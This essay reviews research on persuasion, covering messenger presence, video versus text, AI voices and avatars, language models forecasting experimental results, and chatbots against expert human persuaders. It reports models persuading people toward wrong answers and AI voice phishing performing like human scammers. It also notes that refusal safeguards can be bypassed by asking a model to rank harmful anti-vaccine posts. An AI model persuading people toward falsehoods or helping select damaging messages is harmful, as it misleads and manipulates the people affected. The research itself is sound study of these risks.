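*More than scientists*, a study of climate-change videos, more strongly supports the idea that the speaker matters more than the words. The messenger's attributes explained over 21% of the variation in how motivated each viewer felt to act, and viewers responded most to attractive older men filmed in nature. Text measures, including message length and references to the future, explained 3%. Like the word counts in the charisma studies, these measures leave out the argument itself, so the comparison probably understates how much the words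 matter.

### The same message as video and as text

A speaker can seem charismatic without changing anyone's mind. *Voice Persuades* (2019) points out that listeners often resist when they notice that someone is trying to persuade them. An obviously rousing delivery might make them wary. Researchers therefore need to check charisma ratings against measured changes of opinion.

The best-known example of a speaker's appearance influencing an audience is the 1960 debate between John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon. Radio listeners supposedly thought Nixon had won, while television viewers thought Kennedy had. But the two audiences chose how to follow the debate, so they may have favoured different candidates beforehand. *Is bad news on TV tickers good news?* cites later research by James Druckman, who found that people who watched the debate relied more on the candidates' personal traits than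 people who only listened did.

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, avoided self-selection by assigning people at random. They gave 7,609 Americans a selection from 72 messages: 48 political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, participants watched the video, read a transcript that also described the important visuals, or received nothing. They then rated how far they agreed with the message's main claim.

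| Effect on agreement, in standard deviations | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript compared with nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Video compared with transcript | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The advantage of video is small. An increase of 0.08 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of agreement to about the 53rd. But the transcripts did not persuade people much either, and Wittenberg and colleagues acknowledge that up to half of the video's effect came from something other than the information in it. That is fair evidence for the view that presence accounts for much of persuasion, but about half the effect still came from the words and written descriptions, which a better writer could improve.

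The transcripts also put text at a disadvantage, because few people would make a written case by transcribing an advertisement. Wittenberg and colleagues suggest that a proper article might have narrowed the gap. But everyone in the experiment received their assigned message. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in remarks quoted by MIT News that video might be better than text at catching the attention of people scrolling through a newsfeed. Video could then reach more people without persuading each of them any better.

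Video had a clearer effect on whether people believed that an event had taken place, such as a senator making a particular statement. It raised this belief by 0.26 standard deviations for the advertisements and 0.28 for the COVID-19 clips. Seeing a politician speak apparently does more to convince people that he said something than to convince them that he is right.

Video may help more outside politics. *Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention* reports a Dutch trial of an online programme for preventing obesity. The video version reduced both body mass index and energy intake compared with a control group, while the text version reduced only energy intake.

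### Talking, writing and listening

Findings from people watching videos apply poorly to conversation, where people can respond to each other. *Spoken disagreement is more constructive than written disagreement* (Bevis, Schroeder and Yeomans, 2026) paired people who disagreed about issues such as drug legalisation and randomly assigned them to speak or write to each other. People who spoke moved 0.15 standard deviations further towards their partner's position than people who wrote. They also liked their partners more and felt that they understood each other better. In the one experiment that compared video calls with voice alone, seeing the other person's face did not increase understanding or significantly reduce conflict.

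Bevis and colleagues then tested how much of this difference a transcript preserves. They took conversations from an earlier experiment, some spoken and some written, and had 971 new people either listen to them or read them. Listeners judged that the speaking pairs had understood each other better than the writing pairs, by 0.69 standard deviations. Among readers the gap was 0.41, so roughly three-fifths of it remained without the voices. The difference in perceived conflict fell from 0.40 among listeners to a statistically insignificant 0.09 among readers.

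People choose different words when they speak than when they write, and a reader can see the difference. In a related analysis of the conversations, Bevis and colleagues found that speakers expressed more agreement and less negative emotion than writers. A persuader could adopt those habits in writing, but the calming effect of the voice itself seems harder to replace. The experiment recorded observers' impressions of a conversation, however, and did not test whether hearing it changed their own opinions.

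A skilled persuader is also supposed to be a good listener. *Listen for a change?* tested this in a field experiment with 1,485 Americans, who each spoke by video for about ten minutes with a professional canvasser about unauthorised immigration. The researchers independently varied whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgment.

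The story reduced prejudice and changed attitudes to policy, and the effects lasted. Participants thought better of canvassers who listened well, and they also thought more about the conversation, but the story was just as persuasive without the listening. This is evidence against the idea that warmth towards a speaker turns into agreement. Roni Porat, one of the researchers, concluded in Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* that listening may do less to change minds than people had thought. But every participant could see and hear a canvasser, so the experiment tested the effect of listening and cannot show whether the same story would have been as persuasive in writing.

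### Chatbots against videos of advocates

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) describes an August 2025 experiment that compared chatbots with people on video. Some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others had a typed conversation with one of four language models, which argued for the same policy. A control group watched an unrelated video.

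The chatbots increased the share of people who supported the policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, and the human advocates' videos increased it by 13.5. Every model did better than the videos, with increases from 18.8 to 22.4 points.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of a human presence, because the chatbots could also answer objections and had more time than the advocates in the videos. The median chatbot wrote 614 words, whereas an advocate speaking at an ordinary 150 words a minute would say 75 to 150 words. If the advocates gained something from their faces and voices, the chatbots' extra arguments may have more than made up for it. The result does show that a persuader without a face or voice can be more persuasive than a short video of a human advocate.

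The ability to reply may not even have helped the chatbots. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) compared eight results from single messages with four from conversations and found no significant difference. Conversations did better by 0.048 on the standardised scale, but the uncertainty ranged from 0.10 worse to 0.20 better. A better-controlled experiment would keep the arguments and length the same, for example by having a person read a chatbot's replies aloud over a video link to half the participants while the other half read them on a screen.

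### AI voices, avatars and people with standing

Developers can now give a language model a voice and a face, so researchers can vary these while keeping the same model. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to one of six conditions. Four groups spoke with an animated avatar that resembled the activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson, an ordinary person or a beluga whale. A fifth group typed to a chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation.

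Immediately after the conversation, people who had spoken with any of the avatars made more sustainable choices in a product-selection task than people who had used the typed chatbot. This is some of the best evidence that embodiment helps an AI persuade. But the avatars added both a voice and a face, and participants spoke instead of typing, so any of these differences could explain the result. The four avatars' effects did not differ significantly. The likeness of a famous activist had no detectable advantage over a whale, although groups of about 96 people are too small to reveal a modest one.

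Most trials of AI voices don't include a text version. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people talked about politics by phone with AI agents that followed the same instructions in either a male or a female voice. The voice's gender made no overall difference, but female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. In Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones*, a researcher describes experiments in which AI voices were more persuasive when their timbre resembled the listener's. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* found that AI voices did about as well as human callers in many of its survey experiments on phone scams.

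*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) tested spoken and typed AI persuasion in separate groups. The spoken AI changed opinions more than a control conversation did, but that group had only 24 people, and they could read a transcript as they listened.

The persuaders in nearly all these experiments were strangers to their audience. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) warns that an AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts, such as friends or doctors. This limitation matters even more for persuasion in person, where standing and presence work together. A patient who has seen the same doctor for ten years may respond to a raised eyebrow, and experiments with a talking whale or a video of an unfamiliar advocate can't measure that effect.

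An experiment could test this by having doctors recommend a vaccine to some of their own patients in person and to others by letter, while an AI system made the same case to a third group. The managers whom Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti trained did have standing with the colleagues who rated them. But the colleagues rated the managers' charisma, and the researchers did not test whether the managers had become better at changing the colleagues' minds.

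## Predicting which message will persuade

Even a persuader with no voice, face or standing could be good at judging which of two messages will work better. Researchers can test a model on this by giving it messages and asking it to predict effects they have already measured. Success would show that the text contains some of the relevant signals, while failure could mean that the signals are absent or hard to learn.

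### Arguments that changed someone's mind

Most persuasive writing comes with no record of whether it persuaded anyone. An exception is r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, explain their reasons and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds reply to the successful argument with a delta (Δ) and explain what convinced them.

In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) studied the forum's discussions from January 2013 to August 2015. They paired each argument that won a delta with a losing argument from the same discussion whose opening reply was as similar as possible in vocabulary. Comparing all the winning arguments with all the losing ones would have shown mainly which topics were easy to argue and which posters were easy to persuade. To measure similarity, they ignored very common words and divided the number of words the two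 replies shared by the number of different words in the two combined. If two replies use 100 different words between them and share 20, the score is 0.2.

Both arguments in a pair addressed the same person and opinion, and they often made similar points. In one discussion, the poster thought people should be allowed to drive at whatever speed felt comfortable. One reply listed legal and practical problems, such as how a court would decide who had caused an accident. The reply that won the delta asked the poster to imagine coming up fast behind a car doing 40 miles an hour on a highway.

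Tan and colleagues used 3,456 pairs to train simple statistical models and another 807 to test them. A model using only length could pick the winning opening reply about 60% of the time, because winning replies tended to be longer. They also used calmer words and linked to more sources. Comparing the reply with the original post gave the best predictions. Successful replies shared a smaller proportion of their content words with the post, perhaps because they brought in new information, but matched it more closely in common words such as "the" and "of".

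A model that used only these measures of overlap chose correctly in 65.1% of the 807 test pairs, compared with 59.6% for a model that counted individual words and 50% for guessing. The overlap measures worked almost as well after the researchers cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one.

Success also varied with when and how often people replied. In busy discussions, the first two people to reply were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth, and early repliers had an advantage even among people new to the forum. People who had some back-and-forth with the poster were more likely to succeed, but those who replied five times or more almost never did. Tan and colleagues do not claim that any of these patterns cause persuasion. A poster who is close to agreeing may be more willing to answer, and exchanges may run long because neither side will give way.

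An accuracy of 65% is modest, but these models only counted features of the wording and could not follow an argument. It is therefore a lower bound on how well the winning argument can be predicted from the text, and a model that understood the arguments might do better. Predicting which posters would change their minds was much harder. In a pilot test, people shown two original posts did no better than chance at telling which author had been open to persuasion. Given one post of each kind, a statistical model would rank the open-minded author higher only about 54% of the time.

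### Similar posts from the same account

The paired arguments on Reddit came from different writers, so some may have won because of the writer's reputation on the forum. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem with PersuasionBench, a test that pairs posts from the same company Twitter account. The two posts in each pair have similar meanings and were published within 45 days of each other, but one received many more likes.

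Suppose a coffee chain posts "Our oat latte is back" and, two weeks later, "You asked. The oat latte is back." If the second post gets three times as many likes, the company's fame cannot explain the difference, and its followers are roughly the same people. But different followers may have been online that day, or a celebrity may have shared one of the posts. Singh and colleagues tried to reduce such differences by removing marketing tied to events, and they collected about 1.57 million pairs, enough for many chance differences to average out.

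Researchers coined the word "transsuasion" for rewriting a message so that it gets a stronger response while the sender, audience, time and channel stay the same. They compare it to translation, which changes the language of a text but keeps its meaning. To study prediction, they asked models which of two posts had received more likes. In a separate task, the models sorted individual posts into three levels of popularity.

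| Model | Correct choice between two posts | Correct level of popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 33% |
| Vicuna-13B | 46.1% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 50.1% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4 | 55.7% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 42.6% |
| Vicuna-13B after special training | 78.8% | 59.5% |

Vicuna-13B, a small open model, was no better than chance at choosing between posts. After Singh and colleagues trained it on 3 million company posts and their like counts, it beat GPT-4o, a general model, by more than 20 percentage points. They tested it on companies and later dates that they had kept out of the training data, so it could not have succeeded just by remembering the answers.

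The gap suggests that the posts contained the relevant signals but that these were hard to learn from ordinary text. Once the model had the feedback that Sap and colleagues found missing from static text, it could use the wording much better. It also received the account's name and sometimes a description of the images, so the improvement did not come from the wording alone.

Professional marketers may not predict much better than general models. Singh and colleagues studied over 1,000 advertisements on which marketers at one large company had spent more than 10 million dollars in about a year. They found no significant correlation between an advertisement's budget and its results, such as clicks or cost per purchase. They took this as a sign that experts cannot predict what will persuade people. The evidence is indirect, because marketers might spend heavily on an advertisement for other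 reasons, such as reaching customers who are hard to win over.

Likes are also a poor measure of persuasion, because people like jokes from companies whose products they will never buy. Singh and colleagues respond that models ranked in a similar order on other tasks, including predicting views of a company's blog posts and opinion changes in an earlier experiment. This makes it less likely that the test measures only an ability specific to Twitter, but blog views measure persuasion no better than likes do.

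The test also measures prediction and writing separately. GPT-4o did little better than chance at choosing between posts, but it scored well when asked to improve unpopular ones. However, those scores came from another model trained to predict likes, not from people.

### Forecasting the results of experiments

Survey experiments measure persuasion better because they compare people who saw a message with a control group. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 of these experiments, with 105,165 American participants and 476 measured effects. For each experiment, they described an imaginary participant to GPT-4, showed it the message real participants had seen and asked how this person would answer the survey question. They repeated this for many imaginary participants, with and without the message.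 The difference between the average answers was the model's forecast of the effect.

GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. Its training data may have included some of the experiments, so the researchers separately checked studies that were still unpublished when it was trained. The correlation for those was 0.90, so memory is an unlikely explanation.

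A high correlation shows that a model can tell strong messages from weak ones, but it can still be badly wrong about how strong they are. Suppose a charity tests four letters and a model forecasts how much each will raise the share of people who donate, with these invented results:

| Letter | Real effect (percentage points) | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 12 |

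The forecasts have a correlation of 1 with the real effects, because doubling every number does not change how closely the two columns rise together. If the charity only wants the best letter, it should trust the model and send D. But suppose D is unavailable and a letter must raise donations by 5 points to cover its costs. If the charity relied on the forecast, it would send C and lose money, because C's real effect is below 5 points.

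Steve Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, reports that in the later version of the study, published in *Nature*, GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Users could halve its forecasts, but they would first need some real trials to check that GPT-4 exaggerates to the same degree for their kind of message. Combining the model's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone.

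Bickley also describes a test of whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. A model may refuse to write such posts but still help someone choose the most damaging one from a collection. Safeguards against writing persuasive messages therefore don't stop people from using a model to predict which messages will persuade.

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) found a similar mix of good rankings and exaggerated effects. GPT-4 took the place of participants in 154 published psychology and management experiments and reproduced 76% of the main effects. But only 19.44% of its estimated ranges for an effect's size included the size measured in the original experiment, and most of its effects were too large.

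Language models' ability to forecast experimental results seems to have improved quickly from one model to the next. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked two models to forecast the results of an experiment on emotions, gender and how people perceive one another. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, close to the 0.87 for the average forecast of 119 human experts. The correlation for GPT-3.5, an older model, was 0.07. Both models received descriptions of the same experiment, so missing information cannot explain the older model's failure.

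Training on experimental results also improves predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on individual answers from a collection of 2.9 million, gathered in 210 past experiments. On studies left out of the training, the model's predictions were 36% closer to the distribution of people's answers than before this training.

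#### Forecasts outside surveys

Hewitt and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, very large trials that compare many treatments at once, some of them in the field. The correlations were lower for these, though comparable to those of expert forecasters. Real behaviour is harder to forecast than survey answers, because someone who is sent a flu vaccine reminder may never open the message, or may intend to get the vaccine and then forget. The treatments in a megastudy can also be so similar that much of their ranking is due to chance, which no forecaster could predict.

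Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 choose between possible outcomes of 319 published field experiments, and it was right about 78% of the time. According to *Simulating Public Opinion*, which reviews this work, accuracy varied widely and was lower for studies on gender and for those outside Western countries. GPT-4's training data may also have included descriptions of some of these experiments. Choosing the right outcome is also easier than estimating the size of an effect.

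Some companies now go further and sell simulated survey respondents as a replacement for real ones. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, is sceptical of this but has no objection to using a model to make predictions. A forecaster can predict an election without talking to voters, then check the prediction against the vote count. Errors in a simulated poll are harder to discover because there is no such count of opinions. Forecasts of persuasion experiments can also be checked, provided that someone eventually runs the experiment.

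### From averages to individuals

A forecast can correctly predict a message's average effect on a group while being wrong about every person in it. Suppose a message raises one person's support for a policy by 10 points and lowers another's by 4. A model that predicts a 3-point rise for each of them gets the average right but fails to predict that the second person's support will fall.

Models have more trouble when an effect differs between people or circumstances, as when a message works on young people but not on their parents. Researchers call this an interaction. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, GPT-4 reproduced 47% of interactions, compared with 76% of main effects. Interactions are also harder to reproduce in studies with people, because detecting them takes more participants, so some of the original findings may be wrong.

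Simulations can also caricature groups. Smith (2026), in the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that simulated responses tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. A persuader relying on them might ignore a group of voters even if a third of its members were open to the argument.

Language models can predict a person's answers poorly even when they have detailed information about that person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested digital twins, which are language models that answer questions as a particular individual, based on what that person has said before. The researchers built each twin from one person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twin with that person on new surveys and experiments. The twins' answers had an average correlation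 of only about 0.2 with those of the people they copied. Predicting individual answers is harder than forecasting an average, because errors about different people cannot cancel out. The study measured people's answers in general, and how far a message moves each person could be harder still to predict.

Most of these tests used GPT-4 or models of a similar age, so newer models may do better. But a larger model will not necessarily have more information about a given person. For example, a customer may distrust salesmen because one cheated her father. That may not be written down anywhere, and 500 survey questions could easily miss it.

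### The speaker behind the words

Predictions based on wording also have to deal with whoever is speaking. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, built a tool that scores English text on 15 dimensions, grouped under Aristotle's logos, ethos and pathos. They include evidence, politeness and urgency. The tool calculates the dimensions from 55 features, most of which it finds by matching words and phrases against fixed lists. If a text contains r matches for every 100 words, the usual score for that feature is

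1 − e^(−0.5r)

Two matches per 100 words give a score of 0.63, and eight give 0.98. Each further match adds less, so repeating "experts agree" in every sentence raises the score only a little. Each dimension's score is the average of its features' scores. Gong and colleagues found that these scores helped predict persuasion in four collections of arguments, though the useful dimensions varied with the topic and the writer's side.

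The index includes authority and credibility only as the wording expresses them. However good its word lists were, it would give Hovland and Weiss's submarine article the same score whether it was attributed to Oppenheimer or to *Pravda*, and it would score a friend's request the same as an identical one from a stranger.

Readers who know little about a speaker tend to infer the rest. *Says Who?* (Weber, Greschner and Klinger, 2026) analysed 4,000 judgements of 800 short arguments by readers in the UK and Ireland. Each reader imagined someone speaking at a town hall meeting, such as a young man saying that zoos waste taxpayers' money. The reader then rated how convincing the argument was and completed a personality test on the speaker's behalf.

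Readers who found an argument more convincing tended to imagine a speaker who was more agreeable (a correlation of 0.39), more conscientious (0.22) and more educated (0.20). This may be a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing about a person improves the impression of everything else. Imagining a pleasant speaker could make an argument more convincing, or a convincing argument could lead readers to imagine a pleasant speaker, and the ratings cannot show which. Readers also pictured very different people behind the same words, with one describing a speaker as "well-educated" and another calling the same speaker "naive".

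Weber and colleagues then had four small open models complete the personality test for each speaker. The models' answers showed no significant link between convincingness and the traits that had correlated with it in readers' answers. A different model, trained on the readers' answers, predicted the traits somewhat better when it was also given how convincing the reader had found the argument. The link was stronger in its predictions than in the readers' answers. So a model can learn this link from examples, but this one did not have to predict how convincing a reader would find the argument.

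The speakers in this study were imaginary strangers, and most of the messages in the survey experiments came from no one the participants knew. Models have done well at forecasting survey respondents' average reaction to messages like these. They may be able to help a health agency predict which of ten vaccine messages will do best in a national survey, but none of these researchers tested whether a model could predict how a particular man would react if his sister sent him one of those messages.

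## Chatbots against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Persuading someone who argues back is a different task from choosing the better of two finished letters. The persuader has to think of something to say, answer objections and decide what to leave out. Researchers have tested whether machines can do this by having them compete with people. In most of these contests both sides type, so the people, like the machines, can't use tone of voice or facial expressions.

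### Project Debater

In 2012 researchers at IBM began building Project Debater, a system that would debate a human champion in front of an audience. They thought it implausible that a single neural network could do the whole job, as Slonim, Bilu and colleagues explained in *An autonomous debating system* (2021), so they divided the work among four components:

- argument mining, which searched about 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence on the topic
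- a library of general arguments that people had written or edited, such as the point that a ban may create a black market
- rebuttal, which listed claims the opponent might make, looked for them in a transcript of the opponent's speech and selected replies
- debate construction, which removed duplicates, grouped the remaining arguments by theme and arranged them into a speech

A synthetic voice then read the speech aloud.

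In February 2019 Project Debater argued for preschool subsidies against Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 world universities championships. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained more votes won. Before the debate, 79% supported subsidies and 13% opposed them, so Project Debater could win over at most 21% of the audience, while Natarajan could win over up to 87%. Nature Asia reported that Natarajan won, but the lopsided starting vote makes the result hard to interpret.

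A larger comparison covered opening speeches on 78 topics. Fifteen people rated each speech without knowing its source. Project Debater scored higher than every other automatic system, including a version of GPT-2, but significantly lower than expert human debaters. In Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, Slonim said the system was "still somewhat inferior on average". The ratings measured whether people thought a speech was good, and nobody checked whether the speeches had changed the raters' minds.

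Some of Project Debater's mistakes came from missing the point of a debate. When the topic was whether to increase the use of artificial insemination, it brought in arguments about livestock. Slonim and colleagues also compared its best and worst performances on another 36 topics. Apart from large errors of this kind, the clearest difference was the total length of its speeches, which averaged 1,496 words on topics where it scored well and 793 where it scored badly.

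Slonim and colleagues at IBM concluded that debate was an area where "humans still prevail". They expected progress to require new methods, partly because there were too few records of structured debates to train a system on. Language models avoided this shortage by learning from text of all kinds, and they handle every part of a debate with a single network, an approach the IBM team had ruled out.

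### Level on average

*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025) tested GPT-4, a general-purpose model, on polarised American political issues with 4,955 people. Its messages were about as persuasive as those of human persuasion experts, and more persuasive on some issues. Instructing the model to play a partisan added little to their persuasiveness.

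*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled 12 separate results from seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, and found that models and people were about equally persuasive on average. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a plausible range from 0.05 in favour of people to 0.09 in favour of models.

That average combines very different contests, including live political arguments and comparisons of short health messages. The researchers estimated that about 76% of the variation among the 12 results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 results came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by then.

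The researchers found that the format, the model and the topic each made no significant difference on its own. When they analyzed all three together, models did much better compared with people in conversations than in single messages, by 0.49 standard deviations. But this analysis estimated six quantities from only 12 results, and the researchers warned that a formula can fit so little data closely by chance.

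### Paying both sides

One of the seven studies was an early version of the work that Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) report in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. People in such comparisons often gain nothing by persuading anyone, so they may make little effort. To avoid this problem, Liu, Salvi and colleagues rewarded success. They recruited 1,242 people online and made some of them persuaders and the rest quiz takers. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

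Each quiz had ten questions, each with two possible answers. For every question, a computer chose at random whether the persuader should argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Some quiz takers chatted with a human persuader and others with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the advice might be unhelpful.

| Persuader argued for | Quiz takers who chose that answer: Claude | Quiz takers who chose that answer: paid humans |
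|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |

Whether the persuader argued for the right or wrong answer was random, so someone who ignored them would still choose the suggested answer about half the time. Measured from 50%, Claude raised agreement by 17.5 percentage points and the human persuaders by 9.9. The effect on accuracy depended on whether the persuader argued for the right answer. Quiz takers working alone got 70.2% of the questions right, compared with 55.1% when Claude argued for wrong answers and 62.4% when a person did.

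Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by roughly one point with each further question, while the humans neither improved nor declined. Claude's decline was concentrated on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues found that after a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, that person went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. A persuader who deals with the same person repeatedly can evidently acquire a bad reputation within a few minutes.

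Liu and colleagues examined whether wording could explain Claude's lead over the human persuaders. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, five times as many as the humans. It also used more words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", and quiz takers were more likely to comply with persuaders who used them. When the researchers considered several features of the wording together, only the use of these words still accounted for a significant part of Claude's lead.

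Results from a second model, DeepSeek v3, cast some doubt on that explanation. It used such words even more often than Claude, but overall it did not persuade significantly more people than the human persuaders from the first experiment. It beat them only when arguing for wrong answers. Messages with more words of certainty may also be convincing for another reason, such as a detailed explanation, which a word count would miss.

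The human persuaders had a reason to try hard, but they were ordinary members of an online panel, so the comparison is between a model and motivated amateurs.

### Finding stronger opponents

Kobi Hackenburg of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, and seven colleagues looked for much better persuaders. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting data so that they couldn't later choose the analysis with the most striking result.

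The first three experiments concerned ten positions on British policy, such as abolishing the two-child benefit cap, keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. Each persuadee rated a position on three scales from 0 to 100. A web application then randomly assigned the persuadee to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control conversation in which an AI discussed a non-political topic. The two sides alternated messages for up to ten turns, and the persuadee could leave after the second. A typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes. Persuadees then rated the position again.

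Human persuaders logged on during fixed four-hour periods each day so the application could match them with persuadees as they arrived. AI and human persuaders therefore drew on the same pool of persuadees at the same times. But persuadees assigned to a human sometimes had to wait, and some never got a partner. If impatient people gave up more often in the human groups, the persuadees who remained would no longer be comparable to those in the AI groups. Hackenburg and colleagues found that neither the missed matches nor the longer waits changed the AI's advantage. About one in 20 people left partway through, and the AI was still more persuasive after the researchers adjusted for this.

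The experiments used five groups of human persuaders, 295 people in all:

- random laypeople, recruited from the same online panel as the persuadees
- tournament winners, laypeople who had come through a four-round online persuasion contest
- elite debaters, who had competed at world championship level
- coached elite debaters, 43 of the same debaters after further training
- professional canvassers, 19 people from a British fundraising firm whose typical member had held about 10,000 persuasive conversations

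Hackenburg and colleagues gave the expert persuaders time to prepare and financial incentives. The experts could choose their issues and research them in advance, and they competed for bonuses of £1,000. The elite debaters each had about five practice conversations with real persuadees before the first experiment. The canvassers received the issues a week ahead and earned £140 an hour, plus cash prizes.

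The debaters and canvassers competed against six models: two versions of Claude Opus, two OpenAI models, and one model each from Google and xAI. The researchers told every model to persuade by providing information. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes a 2025 study of 19 models in which this strategy worked best.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
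| Random laypeople | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The canvassers moved persuadees 6.9 points further than the control conversation did, so the AI's effect was nearly twice theirs. Skill helped people persuade, since the elite debaters closed almost half the gap between random laypeople and the AI. The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, despite having had thousands of conversations. Some of what they learned from talking to people for a living may be of little use in a chat window.

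Clark notes in *Import AI 462* that the two Claude models were the most persuasive. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Claude.) People were less persuasive than the models overall, and this result did not depend on a single unusually persuasive model.

### Coaching people and slowing the AI down

The debaters might have lost because they had never seen how their opponent argued. For the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues built a coaching tool for the 43 who returned. Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read the instructions it had received. They could also reread their own conversations, see how far each had moved the persuadee, and check what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

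This was the first feedback the debaters had received on their results. They narrowed the gap, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The researchers then made one group of AI persuaders wait as long as a debater would before each reply and keep its messages to the debaters' average length. In the first experiment, elite debaters had written about 51 words per message and taken about 92 seconds to reply. A language model can write several paragraphs in that time.

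Length proved difficult to control, because some models wrote more than the instructions allowed and others wrote less. The researchers therefore changed the target each day to correct for what had already happened. If E is the debaters' average length, p the share of the planned conversations already collected and M the model's average so far, the next target is

(E − p × M) / (1 − p)

If 40% of the conversations are complete and the model has averaged 60 words, the next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. Averaging 45 words over the remaining 60% would bring the final average to 51.

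With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0. The AI made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

Persuadees rated the slower AI's arguments about 12 points weaker and felt they had learned less from it, by a similar margin. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much. They also rated the slower AI 7.5 points more human, but this did not make up for its having less to say.

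### More facts or a better understanding of people

An AI could win these contests in at least two ways. It might identify what worries a particular person and choose the argument that will persuade them. Or it might give more reasons and evidence than a human could type in the same time, so that something is likely to work.

The results under limits on length and speed suggest that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information. If the AI had been much better at reading people, it should have beaten the debaters when each side used 51 words, but they tied. Project Debater also did best on topics where it had plenty of material, though its audience was judging speeches.

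Data on claim density support the same conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 conditions, each a group of conversations with a particular kind of human or AI persuader. The number of claims in a typical conversation, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions. Each doubling of the number of claims went with about the same gain in persuasion, so each additional claim went with a smaller gain. The pattern was nearly as strong among human persuaders alone and among AI persuaders alone.

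After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI was small and not statistically significant. This suggests that people who made as many claims as an AI would persuade about as well.

The relationship held whether or not the claims were accurate. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less so. People have little chance to check a figure about pension costs in the middle of a conversation, so an inaccurate figure may be just as persuasive.

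These results don't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. There were only thirteen conditions, and they differed in much besides the number of claims. Stronger models, for example, might both state more facts and select facts that matter more to a particular person. The models that made the most claims would then persuade the most people even if only the selection mattered. Similarly, debaters who type quickly may make more claims, but they may also explain them more clearly and leave fewer objections unanswered.

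The experiment with the slower AI is better evidence, because the researchers assigned persuadees to it at random. It shows that the AI's advantage depended on writing more, or faster, or both. But an AI limited to 51 words has to drop some of its explanations, its acknowledgement of what the persuadee said and its answers to minor objections, as well as facts. Persuadees felt 6.8 points less understood by the slower AI, so the limits may also have removed some of its skill at dealing with people.

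A cleaner test would hold length and speed constant and vary only the content. Some AI persuaders could write 150 words of facts, while others used the same number of words to tell a story or ask about the person's own experience. The researchers told all the models in these experiments to provide information, which partly explains why they relied so heavily on facts. Another strategy might have worked nearly as well, or better with some people.

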